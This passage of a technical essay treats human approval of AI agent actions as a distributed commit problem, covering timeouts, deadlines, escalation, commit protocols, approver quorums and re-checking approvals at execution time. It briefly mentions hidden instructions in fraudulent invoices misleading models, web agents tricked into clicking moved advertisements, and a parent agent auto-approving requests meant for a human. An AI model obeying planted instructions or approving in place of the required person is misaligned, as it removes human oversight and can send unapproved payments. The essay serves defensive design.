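If a yes arrives just as the timeout expires, badly written software could act on both. The code that handles timeouts looks up the transaction, finds no answer and starts to abort. Before it finishes, the code that handles answers finds the same transaction still staged, stores the yes and lets the payment go out. Because of the abort, the agent reports that the invoice is unpaid, a colleague pays it by hand, and the supplier receives two payments totalling 8,400 euros.

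To prevent this, the coordinator has to check the state and change it in one indivisible step. The yes and the timeout each try to replace *staged* with a new state, on the condition that the transaction is still staged. The first attempt succeeds and the second fails:

| | The yes is first | The timeout is first |
|---|---|---|
| First write | Staged → approved | Staged → aborted |
| Second write | The abort fails | The yes fails |
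| Result | The coordinator makes its final check and commits, and the executor sends 4,200 euros | Nothing goes out, and the participants discard what they prepared |
| Message to the manager | Your approval was recorded | Your answer came too late and nothing was paid |

The order of the writes decides the outcome, regardless of the time on the manager's phone. This is a little unfair to her if she tapped yes at 16:57:59 and had a slow connection. But clocks on different devices disagree, and the coordinator can't reopen a transaction that other people already believe is closed. She will need a new request and may have to pay the late fee.

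A yes that arrives after the abort must also have no effect. By then the agent may have staged a new payment of 4,284 euros, including the fee, that the manager hasn't approved. Mohan and colleagues give a transaction a new name when someone resubmits it after an abort. Temporal's sample similarly gives each request an identifier and ignores any answer whose identifier doesn't match the pending request's.

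### What waiting costs

A staged transaction can block other work while it waits for an answer. Money that the bank has reserved for one invoice can't pay another, and a colleague can't safely correct an invoice that has a ledger entry waiting to go through. In *Right to History* (2026), a design for keeping verifiable records of agents' actions, the system sets aside the cost of an action from the agent's budget while a person decides. After a refusal or a timeout, it charges about a fifth of that cost and releases the rest. The charge might discourage an agent from staging actions that nobody wants, but it would also apply when the manager didn't answer because they were on holiday.

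Other work may have to wait as well. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) sets out rules for actions that the software has put on hold because it lacks the context to judge them. Any action that needs the result of a held action must also wait, but unrelated actions should continue. A session can have only a limited number of held actions, after which the system refuses new ones. The same rules would suit actions waiting for a person. For example, the email to the supplier has to wait for the transfer, but the agent can start on the next invoice. *Agent-First Tool API* gives the agent an estimated waiting time, which it can use to plan or pass on to the user.

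The most awkward problem comes from holds that expire by themselves, as card holds do. A hotel that holds a room for 30 minutes can sell it to someone else after that. If the coordinator still counts the hotel's yes vote, it may commit, pay for the flight and then find that the room is gone.

Mohan and colleagues let a human operator force a blocked participant to commit or abort, and warned that misuse could leave one part of a transaction committed and the rest aborted. They suggested that the operator first telephone the coordinator's site to find out the decision. An expiring hold has the same effect as a forced abort, but nobody checks the decision first.

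### Setting the deadline

A database's timeout is based on the longest a reply could take, including the time for messages to travel in both directions. *Distributed Recovery* notes that this is hard to calculate even for machines, because it depends on factors such as system load and clock accuracy. A person's reply has no maximum time, so it makes more sense to base the timeout on how long the participants can keep their promises.

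Suppose an agent is booking a trip. The hotel holds a room for 30 minutes, the airline holds a seat for 24 hours, and the release takes 2 minutes. Both holds have to last until the release is finished, so the traveler has 30 − 2 = 28 minutes to answer. The airline's longer hold makes no difference. In general, if the holds expire at times *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ and the release takes time *r*,

answer deadline = min(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ) − *r*.

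The formula uses clock times because holds often start before the request goes out. If the agent reserved the room five minutes before the traveler received the request, she has only 23 minutes left to answer. The release time *r* should allow for a slow release and the coordinator's final check. The approval record should also expire at the answer deadline. Otherwise, the coordinator could commit too late even if the traveler said yes in time.

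The invoice transaction has no holds, but the late fee sets a similar limit. The manager has to answer by 16:58 to leave two minutes for the release.

Twenty-eight minutes isn't long for someone who may be at lunch. The company could look for a hotel with longer holds, or the agent could ask the traveler before reserving the room. In the second case, she would approve the trip with a maximum price for a particular room, and the coordinator would reserve the room once she had approved. If the room was no longer available or cost more than her maximum, the coordinator would abort. Asking first gives her more time to answer, but the trip is more likely to be aborted after she approves it.

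Reminders have to fit the deadline too. An example from Cloudflare sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24, which seems reasonable for an expense claim. For the trip, the reminder would have to go out within the first ten minutes or so to be much help.

### Abort, wait or ask someone else

Aborting is the best default for a transaction with reserved resources or a real deadline. It leaves the outside world as it was, and the agent can propose the action again.

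Waiting can be better if nothing is on hold and the request won't go out of date. If an agent proposes deleting some old drafts, the proposal can stay in a queue until Monday without harm. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for enforcing company rules on agents, lets each organization choose whether a timeout ends an action or leaves it pending. But AWS lists approval workflows without timeouts or escalation among common mistakes, because the agent stalls whenever the reviewer is away. Even a request to delete old drafts should have an expiry date.

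Asking someone else keeps human judgement in the process and may still meet the deadline. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls this escalation. The system sends the decision to a person, an agent with more authority or an outside workflow, and resumes only when it gets a response. The last person in the chain can also be away, so the transaction still needs a final deadline.

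The substitute must also be entitled to vote. The coordinator lists the required voters when it opens the transaction, so the list could require a vote from the finance manager or, from 16:30, the treasurer. If the coordinator chose a substitute only after the manager failed to answer, it would be changing the list of voters after voting had begun.

It matters whether the substitute is a person. Scarab Project's *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, the documentation for an open-source agent runtime, describes automatically denying requests that time out. But it also describes passing requests that a human operator hasn't handled to a parent agent, which may approve certain types automatically. If the parent agent approved a payment that needed the manager's judgement, the payment would go ahead without that judgement.

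### The case for paying anyway

Suppose the manager still hasn't answered at 16:58, and every software check has passed. If the payment is wrong, sending it loses 4,200 euros. If the payment is right, not sending it costs 84 euros. Let *p* be the probability that the payment is wrong. The expected cost is then 4,200*p* for paying and 84(1 − *p*) for aborting. The two are equal when

4,200*p* = 84(1 − *p*), so *p* = 84/4,284 ≈ 2%.

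Paying is therefore cheaper on average if fewer than one in 51 such payments is wrong. At an error rate of 1%, paying costs an average of 42 euros and aborting about 83. At 5%, paying costs 210 euros and aborting about 80. A company with good automatic checks could easily have an error rate below 2%, so this is a serious argument for paying.

However, the company needs the error rate for *unanswered* requests, which may be higher than the rate for all requests. The manager may not have answered because something looked odd and she is trying to reach the supplier. Fraudsters who learn that the company pays when nobody answers can also send a fake invoice while she is on holiday. The calculation also leaves out the treasurer, who might be able to check the invoice in time worth much less than 84 euros.

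Even if paying is cheaper, the coordinator can't count silence as a yes, because the protocol requires an actual yes from every voter. Suppose the manager taps no at 16:57 while she is in an elevator with no signal. Her vote doesn't arrive, and a coordinator that counted silence as a yes would send a payment she had refused. If the system that delivers the requests broke down, that coordinator would approve every pending payment while nobody could object.

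Some software still lets users allow commands to run when approval is unavailable. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the agent blocks a command that needs approval if it can't reach an approval screen, but the user can change this fallback so that the command runs.

If the company wants payments to go out even when the manager doesn't answer, she can authorize them in advance. For example, she could allow payments of up to 5,000 euros to existing suppliers if all checks pass and she hasn't answered two minutes before a late fee applies. The coordinator would then count this authorization, which she could withdraw at any time, as her yes. Her silence would only be one of the conditions for using it.

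She can use the 2% figure to decide whether to give this permission. If she gives it, she also accepts the risk that she will want to refuse a transfer but be unable to answer in time, for example because she is in an elevator. As AWS points out, a standing permission means that she exercises her judgement when she grants it rather than when the agent acts, and at that point she hasn't seen the invoice. Naming the treasurer as a substitute seems better for a transfer that the company probably can't get back.

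### What agent software does on a timeout

The documentation for current software describes quite different behavior:

| Source | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The agent stays paused indefinitely. For a long wait, the developer can let the process exit and resume it later |
| Cloudflare | The wait ends after a time the developer sets, seven days in the example. The developer's code then escalates or rejects |
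| Temporal | The sample cancels the action after five minutes by default |
| AWS | After a time the developer sets, the workflow can go to a second reviewer or to management, or fall back to a safe action, typically blocking the operation |
| OpenClaw | The agent blocks the command if no approval screen is reachable, unless the user has changed the fallback |
| Scarab Project | The runtime denies the request, after five minutes for one built-in tool |

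LangGraph also waits indefinitely. Researchers mostly favor denying the action. Errico recommends denial when a person doesn't answer. For actions that the software itself has put on hold, Errico requires denial by default and forbids letting the action through on a timeout. In *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, a timeout is one of the events that can end the wait. If the person approves the action, the software only evaluates it again.

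None of these sources recommends treating silence as approval, but a developer can do so by accident. In Cloudflare's example of timeout handling, the approval step returns an empty result when time runs out, and the developer's code has to check for it. A simpler example on the same page processes the expense right after the approval step, without that check. If its timeout works the same way, the code would process an expense that nobody had approved. An executor that requires a commit entry would catch this mistake.

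A system can also stop waiting too early. On AWS's hosting service for agents, if code waiting for a reviewer keeps the agent from answering routine health checks, the service shuts down the session after 15 minutes, even if the developer allowed the reviewer a full day. The coordinator should therefore keep deadlines in durable storage, so that they don't depend on how long the agent's process stays alive.

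Finally, the log should distinguish a timeout from a refusal. If the manager refuses a payment, the agent should drop it or change it. If she never saw the request, the agent can reasonably ask again the next morning. Recording both as "denied" would also hide how often requests go unanswered, which the company needs to know to set sensible deadlines.

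## Can a different protocol remove the waiting?

An approval system waits first for the manager's answer and then, once everyone has voted yes, for the coordinator's decision. If the coordinator crashes before announcing that decision, the participants block. Better protocols than two-phase commit can remove most of this blocking, but they don't shorten the wait for the manager's answer.

### How three-phase commit avoids blocking

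*Nonblocking Commit Protocols* (Skeen, 1981) shows exactly when a protocol can block. In two-phase commit, a bank is in one of four states: initial (it hasn't voted), waiting (it has voted yes but hasn't heard the decision), committed or aborted. A state's concurrency set contains every state that other machines may be in at the same time. If Bank A is waiting, its concurrency set contains all four states, because another machine may not have voted yet, may also be waiting, or may already have committed or aborted.

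Skeen calls a state committable if a machine can reach it only after every vote was yes. A protocol never blocks a working machine if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. No state has both "committed" and "aborted" in its concurrency set.
2. No state that isn't committable has "committed" in its concurrency set.

Suppose every machine except Bank A has crashed. Bank A can safely abort only if no other machine can have committed. It can safely commit only if every vote was yes and no other machine can have aborted. Neither condition holds in the waiting state of two-phase commit, so Bank A must keep waiting.

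Three-phase commit adds a buffer state between waiting and committed. When all the votes are yes, the coordinator first tells the banks to prepare to commit. Each bank enters the buffer state and acknowledges the message, and the coordinator sends the commit message only after every bank has acknowledged. No machine can get more than one step ahead of another, which changes the concurrency sets:

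| Bank's state | Others' possible states in two-phase commit | Others' possible states in three-phase commit |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial, waiting, aborted | Initial, waiting, aborted |
| Waiting | Initial, waiting, aborted, committed | Initial, waiting, aborted, buffer |
| Buffer | Does not exist | Waiting, buffer, committed |
| Committed | Waiting, committed | Buffer, committed |
| Aborted | Initial, waiting, aborted | Initial, waiting, aborted |

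If the coordinator crashes, the surviving machines choose a backup coordinator. The backup commits if its concurrency set contains "committed" and otherwise aborts, so it aborts if it is in the waiting state and commits if it is in the buffer state. Before announcing the decision, the backup moves the other surviving machines into its own state, so that if it crashes too, the next backup will decide the same way.

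The extra phase adds another round of messages. To avoid some of them, Skeen suggests running the full protocol on a few machines, at least three, and two-phase commit on the rest.

Suppose one of the voters is the finance manager. No participant can enter the buffer state until she votes yes. If the coordinator crashes before she answers, the backup aborts, even if she was about to approve the payment. The extra phase can help only after she has answered, when the rest of the process takes seconds anyway.

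Making the human approver the coordinator wouldn't help either. If she stopped responding, the software could replace her with a backup, but the backup could commit only if she had already told the participants to prepare to commit.

Skeen also assumes that the network never fails and that it reliably reports when a machine has crashed. But the manager's phone can lose its signal, and no network can report that she won't answer.

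### What happens when the network splits

Three-phase commit can lose money if the network fails. Suppose the coordinator tells both banks to prepare to commit, but only Bank A gets the message. The coordinator then crashes, and the connection between the banks fails too. Each bank treats the other machines as crashed and decides alone. Bank A is in the buffer state, so it commits and takes $5 out of the account. Bank B is still waiting, so it aborts and never adds the $5 to the receiving account.

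In *A Formal Model of Crash Recovery in a Distributed System*, Skeen and Stonebraker (1983) proved that every protocol that never makes a machine block has this problem if a network split can lose messages. Their proof takes a transaction that commits normally and considers what each bank would do if the network split after each step. Both banks would abort if the split came before the first step and commit if it came after the last, so there must be a first step after which at least one bank would commit. But each step changes the state of only one bank, so the other would still abort, as it would have done one step earlier, and a split at that moment would leave one bank committed and the other aborted.

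A protocol can survive a split into two groups if the network returns every undelivered message to its sender, but even then it can't survive a split into more groups. Approval requests have no such guarantee. An email to a wrong address usually bounces, but a notification to a phone in an elevator may sit in a queue.

Skeen and Stonebraker add that two machines have no reason to use anything more elaborate than two-phase commit if they usually can't tell a crash from a broken connection. The manager's phone and the coordinator are in this position, so they would gain nothing from a more complicated protocol.

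### How Paxos Commit stores the votes

When a network splits, a protocol can at best let one group of machines continue while the others wait. Gray and Lamport's Paxos Commit lets the majority continue. Earlier protocols mostly tried to replace a failed coordinator with a new one. Gray and Lamport object that a well-known textbook description of this method doesn't explain what a participant should do if two machines claim to be the coordinator.

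Paxos Commit stores the votes on 2*F* + 1 machines called acceptors and keeps working as long as *F* + 1 of them, a majority, can communicate. Three acceptors can tolerate one failure, and five can tolerate two. Any two majorities share at least one acceptor, so a later majority always includes a machine that took part in an earlier decision.

With three acceptors, the invoice payment would work like this:

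1. The ledger, payment and mail software and the manager's approval app each send their vote to the acceptors.
2. Each acceptor saves the votes and reports them to the leader, the machine currently acting as coordinator.
3. A vote is final once two acceptors have saved it. If all four votes are final and all are yes, the transaction is committed.
4. If a vote is missing when time runs out, or the leader fails, the current or a new leader starts another round with a higher number. It asks the acceptors what they have saved, and they stop accepting messages from lower-numbered rounds.
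5. If the replies show that a vote may already be final, the leader has to keep it. If not, the leader proposes an abort for the missing voter.

The round numbers prevent two competing leaders from causing contradictory decisions, though the leaders may still slow each other down. The numbers also settle the race between a late yes and a timeout when several machines keep the records. Once two acceptors have saved the manager's yes, no leader can replace it with an abort, but if two have saved the abort first, her yes has no effect.

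With *F* = 0 there is only one acceptor, and Paxos Commit becomes two-phase commit. Gray and Lamport also describe a faster version, in which the acceptors report directly to the participants. For *N* participants and no failures, the costs are:

| | Two-phase commit | Paxos Commit | Faster Paxos Commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message delays | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Messages | 3*N* − 1 | (*N* + 1)(*F* + 3) − 4 | *N*(2*F* + 3) − 1 |
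| Messages for the invoice (*N* = 4, *F* = 1) | 11 | 16 | 19 |
| Writes to durable storage | *N* + 1 | *N* + *F* + 1 | *N* + *F* + 1 |

A message delay is the time one message takes to arrive, and messages sent at the same time share a delay. One extra delay is negligible compared with the 73 minutes the manager took to answer. Guerraoui and Wang's *How Fast can a Distributed Transaction Commit?* describes a protocol that adds even less overhead. If at most one of *n* machines can crash, it needs 2*n* messages, two more than the 2*n* − 2 that two-phase commit needs by the same count. So a company doesn't have to accept blocking among its machines to keep the number of messages low.

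Paxos Commit needs one adjustment for human approval, because it commits a transaction as soon as every yes vote is final, which leaves the manager no time to change her mind. To keep the separate *approved* state, the company could give the coordinator's final check its own vote, to be cast last. That vote would be no if the manager had withdrawn her approval by then.

### Why no protocol can guarantee a decision

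Paxos Commit never produces contradictory decisions, however slow the machines or messages are. But it guarantees a decision only if enough machines stay up and messages arrive in time. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1982) proved that some condition of this kind is necessary, because no protocol can guarantee a decision in a system that has no timing guarantees and where even one machine may stop without warning.

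The theorem assumes that machines can run at any speed and that messages can take arbitrarily long. The machines have no synchronized clocks, so they can't use timeouts, and they can't detect that another machine has stopped. They are deterministic, so they can't break a deadlock by choosing at random. Other assumptions make the problem easier, since every message eventually arrives exactly once and without errors, and no machine sends false information.

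The invoice illustrates the first step of the proof. Suppose the ledger, payment and mail software have voted yes. The transaction should commit if the manager also votes yes and nothing fails, but it must abort if she votes no. If nobody receives her vote, the other voters see the same messages whether she voted yes or no, so they must make the same decision in both cases. They have to abort, because she may have voted no. Four yes votes can therefore end in either a commit or an abort, depending on whether hers arrives.

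Fischer and colleagues then show that an unlucky order of messages can keep the system undecided forever. Every message still arrives, but any message that would settle the outcome arrives too late to do so. They conclude that every commit protocol without timing guarantees has a "window of vulnerability", during which a delay in one machine can make all the others wait indefinitely. In the invoice example, the manager's delay kept this window open from 14:07 to 15:20.

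An approval system has clocks, so a single coordinator can abort at 16:58 despite the theorem. The theorem matters more when several copies of the coordinator have to agree on whether her yes arrived in time, which can take longer than expected on a bad network. Dolev and Strong note in *Coordination Problems in Distributed Systems* that protocols using random choices can reduce the probability of running forever to zero, though they can't guarantee a decision by any particular time.

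Skeen and Stonebraker point out that engineers can set a time limit and add checks until they are almost certain that a silent machine has failed. This method doesn't work for a silent manager.

### What the manager and the coordinator can't both know

Even after the manager has answered, a lost message can leave her unsure what will happen. The classic illustration is the two generals problem, which Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, trace to Gray. Two allied generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They win only if they attack at the same time, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture.

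General A sends a messenger to tell General B, "Let's attack at dawn." A won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge that too, and so on.

No number of messages is enough to guarantee that the generals attack together. Suppose some plan works and uses as few messages as possible. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together under this plan, the receiver must attack even if the message gets lost. So the last message is unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan uses as few messages as possible. That leaves only a plan with no messages, but then B would never learn of the attack.

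Halpern and Moses explain the problem by counting levels of knowledge. At the first level, both generals know about the attack. At the second, both know that both know, and each further level adds another "both know that". A fact is common knowledge if both generals know it at every level. A delivered message can add at most one level, so the generals never reach common knowledge. More generally, Halpern and Moses prove that if messages can get lost, sending them can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so anyway.

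The same happens when the manager taps yes. Once her answer arrives, the coordinator has her approval. Once its confirmation arrives, she knows that her answer got through. But the coordinator has no evidence that she received the confirmation. If she sends a receipt, she won't know whether it arrived, and adding more receipts leaves the sender of the last one with the same uncertainty.

The payment can go ahead anyway. The generals have to act together, but here only the coordinator has to act, and it only needs to have received her approval.

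The uncertainty becomes a problem if the manager wants to act too. Suppose she taps yes at 16:55 and gets no confirmation. If she pays by hand, the company may pay twice, but if she does nothing, the invoice may stay unpaid. She can try to withdraw her approval, but that message may also get lost or arrive after the commit point. She is in the same position as a blocked bank. Her phone should show "sent, not confirmed" instead of "approved", and the company should tell employees not to pay by hand until the coordinator confirms that it has aborted.

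A shared clock can provide some certainty without messages. Halpern and Moses note that if everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. If the company has a fixed rule that an approval lapses at its expiry time, and that time is 17:00, the manager and the coordinator can both treat the approval as lapsed then, with a small margin for clocks that disagree. The manager still won't know whether the coordinator committed the payment before then.

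Common knowledge in this strict sense is hard to reach even if no message gets lost. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, give the example of a message that takes either one or two seconds to arrive. If the receiver doesn't know when it was sent, its content may never become common knowledge. By this standard, even two people who shake hands on a deal don't have common knowledge of it, because they perceive the handshake at slightly different moments.

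Gonczarowski and Moses propose a less demanding definition that doesn't require everyone to know something at the same instant. Roughly, it is enough that the sender knows, when sending a message, that the receiver will know its content when it arrives, that the receiver will then know that the sender knew this, and so on. A note sent by carrier pigeon meets this definition if pigeons always arrive safely. But a guarantee that a message will arrive eventually isn't enough to meet a deadline. In their version of the generals' story, the generals can plan an attack for sundown because the messenger is certain to arrive early enough, whereas a message to the manager's phone might not arrive in time.

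### Can someone else answer for the manager?

Replication can keep the manager's decision available when machines fail, but she still has to make it, and extra copies don't add anyone else's approval. In Paxos Commit, the leader can record an abort for a participant that doesn't respond, but only the participant can vote yes.

Dolev and Strong propose giving the commit decision to a "jury", a set of very simple processes that run alongside two-phase commit. This makes blocking less likely but can't rule it out. The jury doesn't evaluate whether the transaction is a good idea.

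A human deputy does consider that, but from their own point of view. The treasurer might check the amount and account number and still not know that the manager is disputing the invoice. The approval record should therefore name the treasurer, and the company should appoint a deputy only if it would accept that person's judgement alone.

A company could also let several people vote and require *k* approvals out of *n*. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of three approvers answers in time with a probability of 70%. Those who answer always approve a correct payment and catch a wrong one half the time. The rule for combining their answers then makes a large difference:

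| Rule | Correct payments that go out | Wrong payments that go out, independent mistakes | Wrong payments that go out, identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named person decides | 70% | 35% | 35% |
| The first of three to answer decides | 97% | 49% | 49% |
| A yes from any of the three is enough | 97% | 73% | 49% |
| Two of the three must say yes | 78% | 28% | 39% |
| All three must say yes | 34% | 4% | 17% |

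If approvers make mistakes independently, requiring approval from two of three people is better than relying on one named person. It releases more correct payments because one approver can be absent, and it stops more wrong ones because two people have to make a mistake before a wrong payment goes through.

But people often make the same mistakes. A convincing fake invoice might fool all three approvers. In that case, requiring approval from two of the three lets more wrong payments through than relying on one person, because two of the three are available more often than that one person is. Each approver may also check less carefully if they expect the others to check.

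The table also shows why a refusal should end a request that needs only one approval. If the agent can keep asking until someone agrees, adding approvers makes a wrong payment more likely to be approved.

The commit protocol can treat the three people as one participant that votes yes once enough of them have approved. Each software check can still block the payment. But if two approvals out of three are enough, no single approver can stop it. A company that wants the manager to keep her veto should require her approval and one other person's.

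People in a quorum are also less interchangeable than acceptors. Any majority of acceptors will do because they only have to store votes and report them accurately, but two junior accountants can't necessarily replace the finance manager and the treasurer.

### Agreement among models

Instead of asking a deputy, the company could ask several language models whether the manager would approve the payment. They can answer in seconds, even while she is on a plane.

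*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary consensus protocols don't suit language models. These protocols assume that a machine always gives the same output for the same input, and that a value stays settled once a majority has accepted it. But a language model may answer the same question differently each time and may change its answer after reading another model's reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, three models answer a math question with 17, 17 and 13. After they exchange their reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13, so the majority answer changes from 17 to 13.

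How often this happens depends on the models. Ruan and colleagues had a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, exchange answers and reasoning with the stronger DeepSeek-R1. On problems from the AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, Llama changed 70 of its 90 answers, while DeepSeek changed 10.

The Aegean protocol accepts an answer only if enough models agree on it for several rounds in a row. On simple math problems, three models were right 85% of the time when one round of agreement was enough, and about 98% of the time when the protocol required two. Requiring three or four rounds took longer and didn't improve the result.

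Waiting for a stable majority can filter out accidental agreement, but the majority can still be wrong. On math olympiad problems, five small models reached the right answer only about 43% of the time when three had to agree. Requiring four or all five to agree didn't help. Current models would solve far more of these, but they can still agree on a wrong answer if they share a blind spot or work from the same false information.

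Aegean comes with a proof that its answers never get worse from one round to the next. The proof assumes that a model shown several answers always produces one at least as good as the best of them. The tests give reason to doubt that assumption. On the AIME problems, Llama scored only 54% after seeing reasoning from DeepSeek, which had scored 70% by itself, so Llama must sometimes have given a worse answer than the one it was shown.

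The proof also measures quality with an "oracle", a function that rates every answer but that none of the models can see. For a math problem, the oracle could check each answer against the correct solution. For the invoice, it would have to take into account what the manager wants. The models can compare the invoice with the order, but neither document shows that she decided this morning to withhold the payment.

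Hidden instructions in a fraudulent invoice may mislead all the models at once, because they all read the same document. Aegean allows for models that stop responding, but it assumes that they otherwise follow the protocol.

Aegean saves time by cancelling the slower models once enough of the others agree. Doing the same with human approvers would be risky, because the slowest approver may be the one phoning the supplier.

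A panel of models can still be useful as an automated check with a veto. If the models all flag an account number that looks wrong, the coordinator should stop the payment. But a unanimous prediction that the manager would approve is still only a prediction, and could at most serve as one condition in a standing permission from her.

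## Is the approval still valid when the action runs?

Bank A kept its account locked after voting yes, so the balance it had checked was still correct when the $5 transfer went through. A person's approval doesn't lock anything. At 15:20, the finance manager approves a request the software prepared at 14:07. Before the money moves, a colleague may edit the supplier's bank details, or the manager may change her mind.

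### The gap between check and use

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may open a file and then opens it by name. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link to a different one, and the program opens that instead.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for the same gap in 66 simulated agent tasks, such as banking and office work, that needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, one call read something and a later call relied on it staying the same. Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans only reduced the number of exposed plans from 55 to 53. Merging the two calls into one tool shortened the gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds, because the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call.

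That solution doesn't work when a person has to answer between the two steps. In the invoice example, the gap was already 73 minutes long when the manager said yes.

Even a delay of a few seconds can matter. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents that operate websites, using pages that changed while the model was deciding what to do. In one case, the agents were told to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 before they clicked. All ten acted on the old price. Most could also be tricked into clicking an advertisement that had moved to where the intended button had been. The three that avoided this selected buttons through the page's code rather than by their position on the screen.

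Jiang and colleagues then gave one of the agents a monitor that stopped an action if the page had changed in a relevant way. The agent failed in all 14 test cases without the monitor, whether or not its instructions included a warning, and in none with it. But the monitor could stop an action because of a harmless change, such as a refreshed advertisement, and a gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the last check and the click.

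### Holding the facts still or checking them again

To close that last gap, Jiang and colleagues suggest two additions to web browsers. The browser could briefly freeze the relevant part of the page while the agent acts. Or the agent could submit its click with a condition, such as that the price hasn't changed since the agent saw it, and the browser would carry out the click only if the condition held.

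An approval system has the same two options. Locking everything from 14:07 until the payment goes out would be a bad idea, because nobody could correct a wrong account number in the meantime. The company also can't lock the supplier's systems, and the manager should be able to withdraw her approval. It makes more sense to check the facts again just before the action runs and hold them fixed only while the change takes effect.

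The brief hold is necessary, as *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) shows with a database that may delete a stored file only if no job refers to it. A check inside the delete command caught references already in the database but missed those a job was adding at that moment, because the command could use a slightly older view of the data. In all 100 tests of the second case, the deletion went through and left a job pointing to a deleted file. When the job and the deletion both had to take the same lock first, no wrong deletions occurred, and the lock added only about 0.2 milliseconds.

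A very short gap causes trouble less often in ordinary use. Zheng and colleagues also tested a design that checks permission in one system and then writes to another. It made unsafe changes in 9.1% of trials when they deliberately withdrew permission between the two steps where they could, but in at most 0.5% when permission changed at random times. However, an attacker might be able to choose the timing, and a company that makes thousands of payments will sometimes have permission change during the gap by chance.

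He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, describe four ways to keep a fact valid until a change is safely stored:

1. The fact and the change are in the same database, which locks both in one transaction.
2. The outside service that owns the fact reserves it for this action until the commit is complete.
3. The outside service joins the commit protocol as a participant.
4. The outside service guarantees the fact until a stated time, and the commit is certain to finish before then.

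The last method requires more than an expiry date. The service has to promise that nothing will change before that date, and the commit needs an enforced maximum duration *b*. If every clock is within ε of the true time, the commit may start at time *t* only if

*t* + *b* + 2ε ≤ end of the guarantee.

Suppose the guarantee ends at 17:00:00, the clocks are accurate to one second, and the commit takes at most 30 seconds. The commit then has to start by 16:59:28.

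The manager's approval can't give that guarantee, because she may withdraw it at any time. Its expiry time only limits how long it can last, so the coordinator still has to check whether she has withdrawn it.

### Five conditions at the moment of commit

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* develops the late check into a general rule called commit-time authorization. When an action takes effect, it must have at least one complete and current justification. A justification has five parts:

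| Part | What must be true | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | An approval for this exact action is still in force | The manager hasn't withdrawn her yes |
| Current premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The invoice is unpaid and the account number is the same |
| Finished dependencies | Everything that had to happen first has happened | A second person has signed, if the rules require it |
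| Match | The request about to run is the approved one | The payee, the amount and the rest of the request are unchanged |
| Permitted path | The task that sent the request may still act | Nobody has cancelled this payment run |

Any one of the five parts can fail while the other four hold. For example, if the manager withdraws her approval, the invoice doesn't change, so a check that looks only for changes to the invoice will still pass.

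The facts often come from different systems. An approval service records who has agreed to what, and another service stores the supplier's details. Each service signs a statement about its own facts. The agent may pass along references to these statements, but it can't write or alter the statements themselves.

It isn't enough for each statement to be true. Suppose someone approves a change to a support ticket's status when the ticket is at version 7 (approval 3 in the paper). Someone then edits the ticket, making it version 8. Approval 4 allows the change for version 8, but the approver later withdraws that approval.

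| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Still in force? | Yes | No |
| Given for the current version? | No | Yes |

No approval now covers a change to version 8. Approval 3 is still in force but isn't for the current version, and approval 4 is for the current version but is no longer in force. A careless program might miss this by checking separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval is for the current version, since both checks would pass.

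In logical notation, the careless program checks that

for every part *p*, there is a justification *J* that satisfies *p*.

Commit-time authorization reverses the order:

there is a justification *J* that satisfies every part *p*.

To enforce this, each signed statement names the justification it belongs to, and the software rejects any mixture.

An action can still run after one justification becomes outdated if another complete one exists. If the company's rules accept approval from either the manager or the treasurer, the payment can go ahead on the treasurer's approval after the manager's has expired. This is reasonable when an approval expires but riskier when someone withdraws it. The manager may have withdrawn hers because she learned that the invoice was fake, and the treasurer may not know. The coordinator in the invoice example therefore treats her withdrawal as an abort. A company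 that uses commit-time authorization could get the same result by requiring her approval in every justification.

A computer-checked proof shows that every committed action has a complete, valid justification, provided that no action bypasses the check and that the check and the action form one indivisible step. To rule out mixtures like the one above, the proof also assumes that the services sign honest statements and never reuse an identifier. The proof can't show that the company has listed all the facts that matter. If the company forgets to list the supplier's account number, the check will allow a payment to a changed account.

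### Approvals stored in another system

A single lock can protect both the approval and the ticket if one database stores them. If they are stored by two services, the ticket service can check whether the approval is still in force, but the approver may withdraw it just after the check.

For this case, the paper proposes a single-use reservation. The approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation for one exact action on one version of the ticket. Each reservation has a unique number and expires quickly. The ticket service then verifies the reservation, marks its number as used and changes the ticket, all in one step.

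Withdrawing an approval does not cancel a reservation that the approval service has already issued. In a test with a simplified clock, a reservation issued at tick 10 was valid through tick 12. Withdrawing the approval at tick 11 had no effect on the reservation, and the ticket service refused it only from tick 13.

If a reservation has lifetime τ and every clock is within ε of the true time, the action can take effect at most

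τ + 2ε

after the approval service issues the reservation. The approval service's clock may be fast by ε, which makes the expiry time up to ε too late. The ticket service's clock may be slow by ε, so it may accept the reservation for another ε after that. With a lifetime of 10 seconds and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, the limit is 10.2 seconds.

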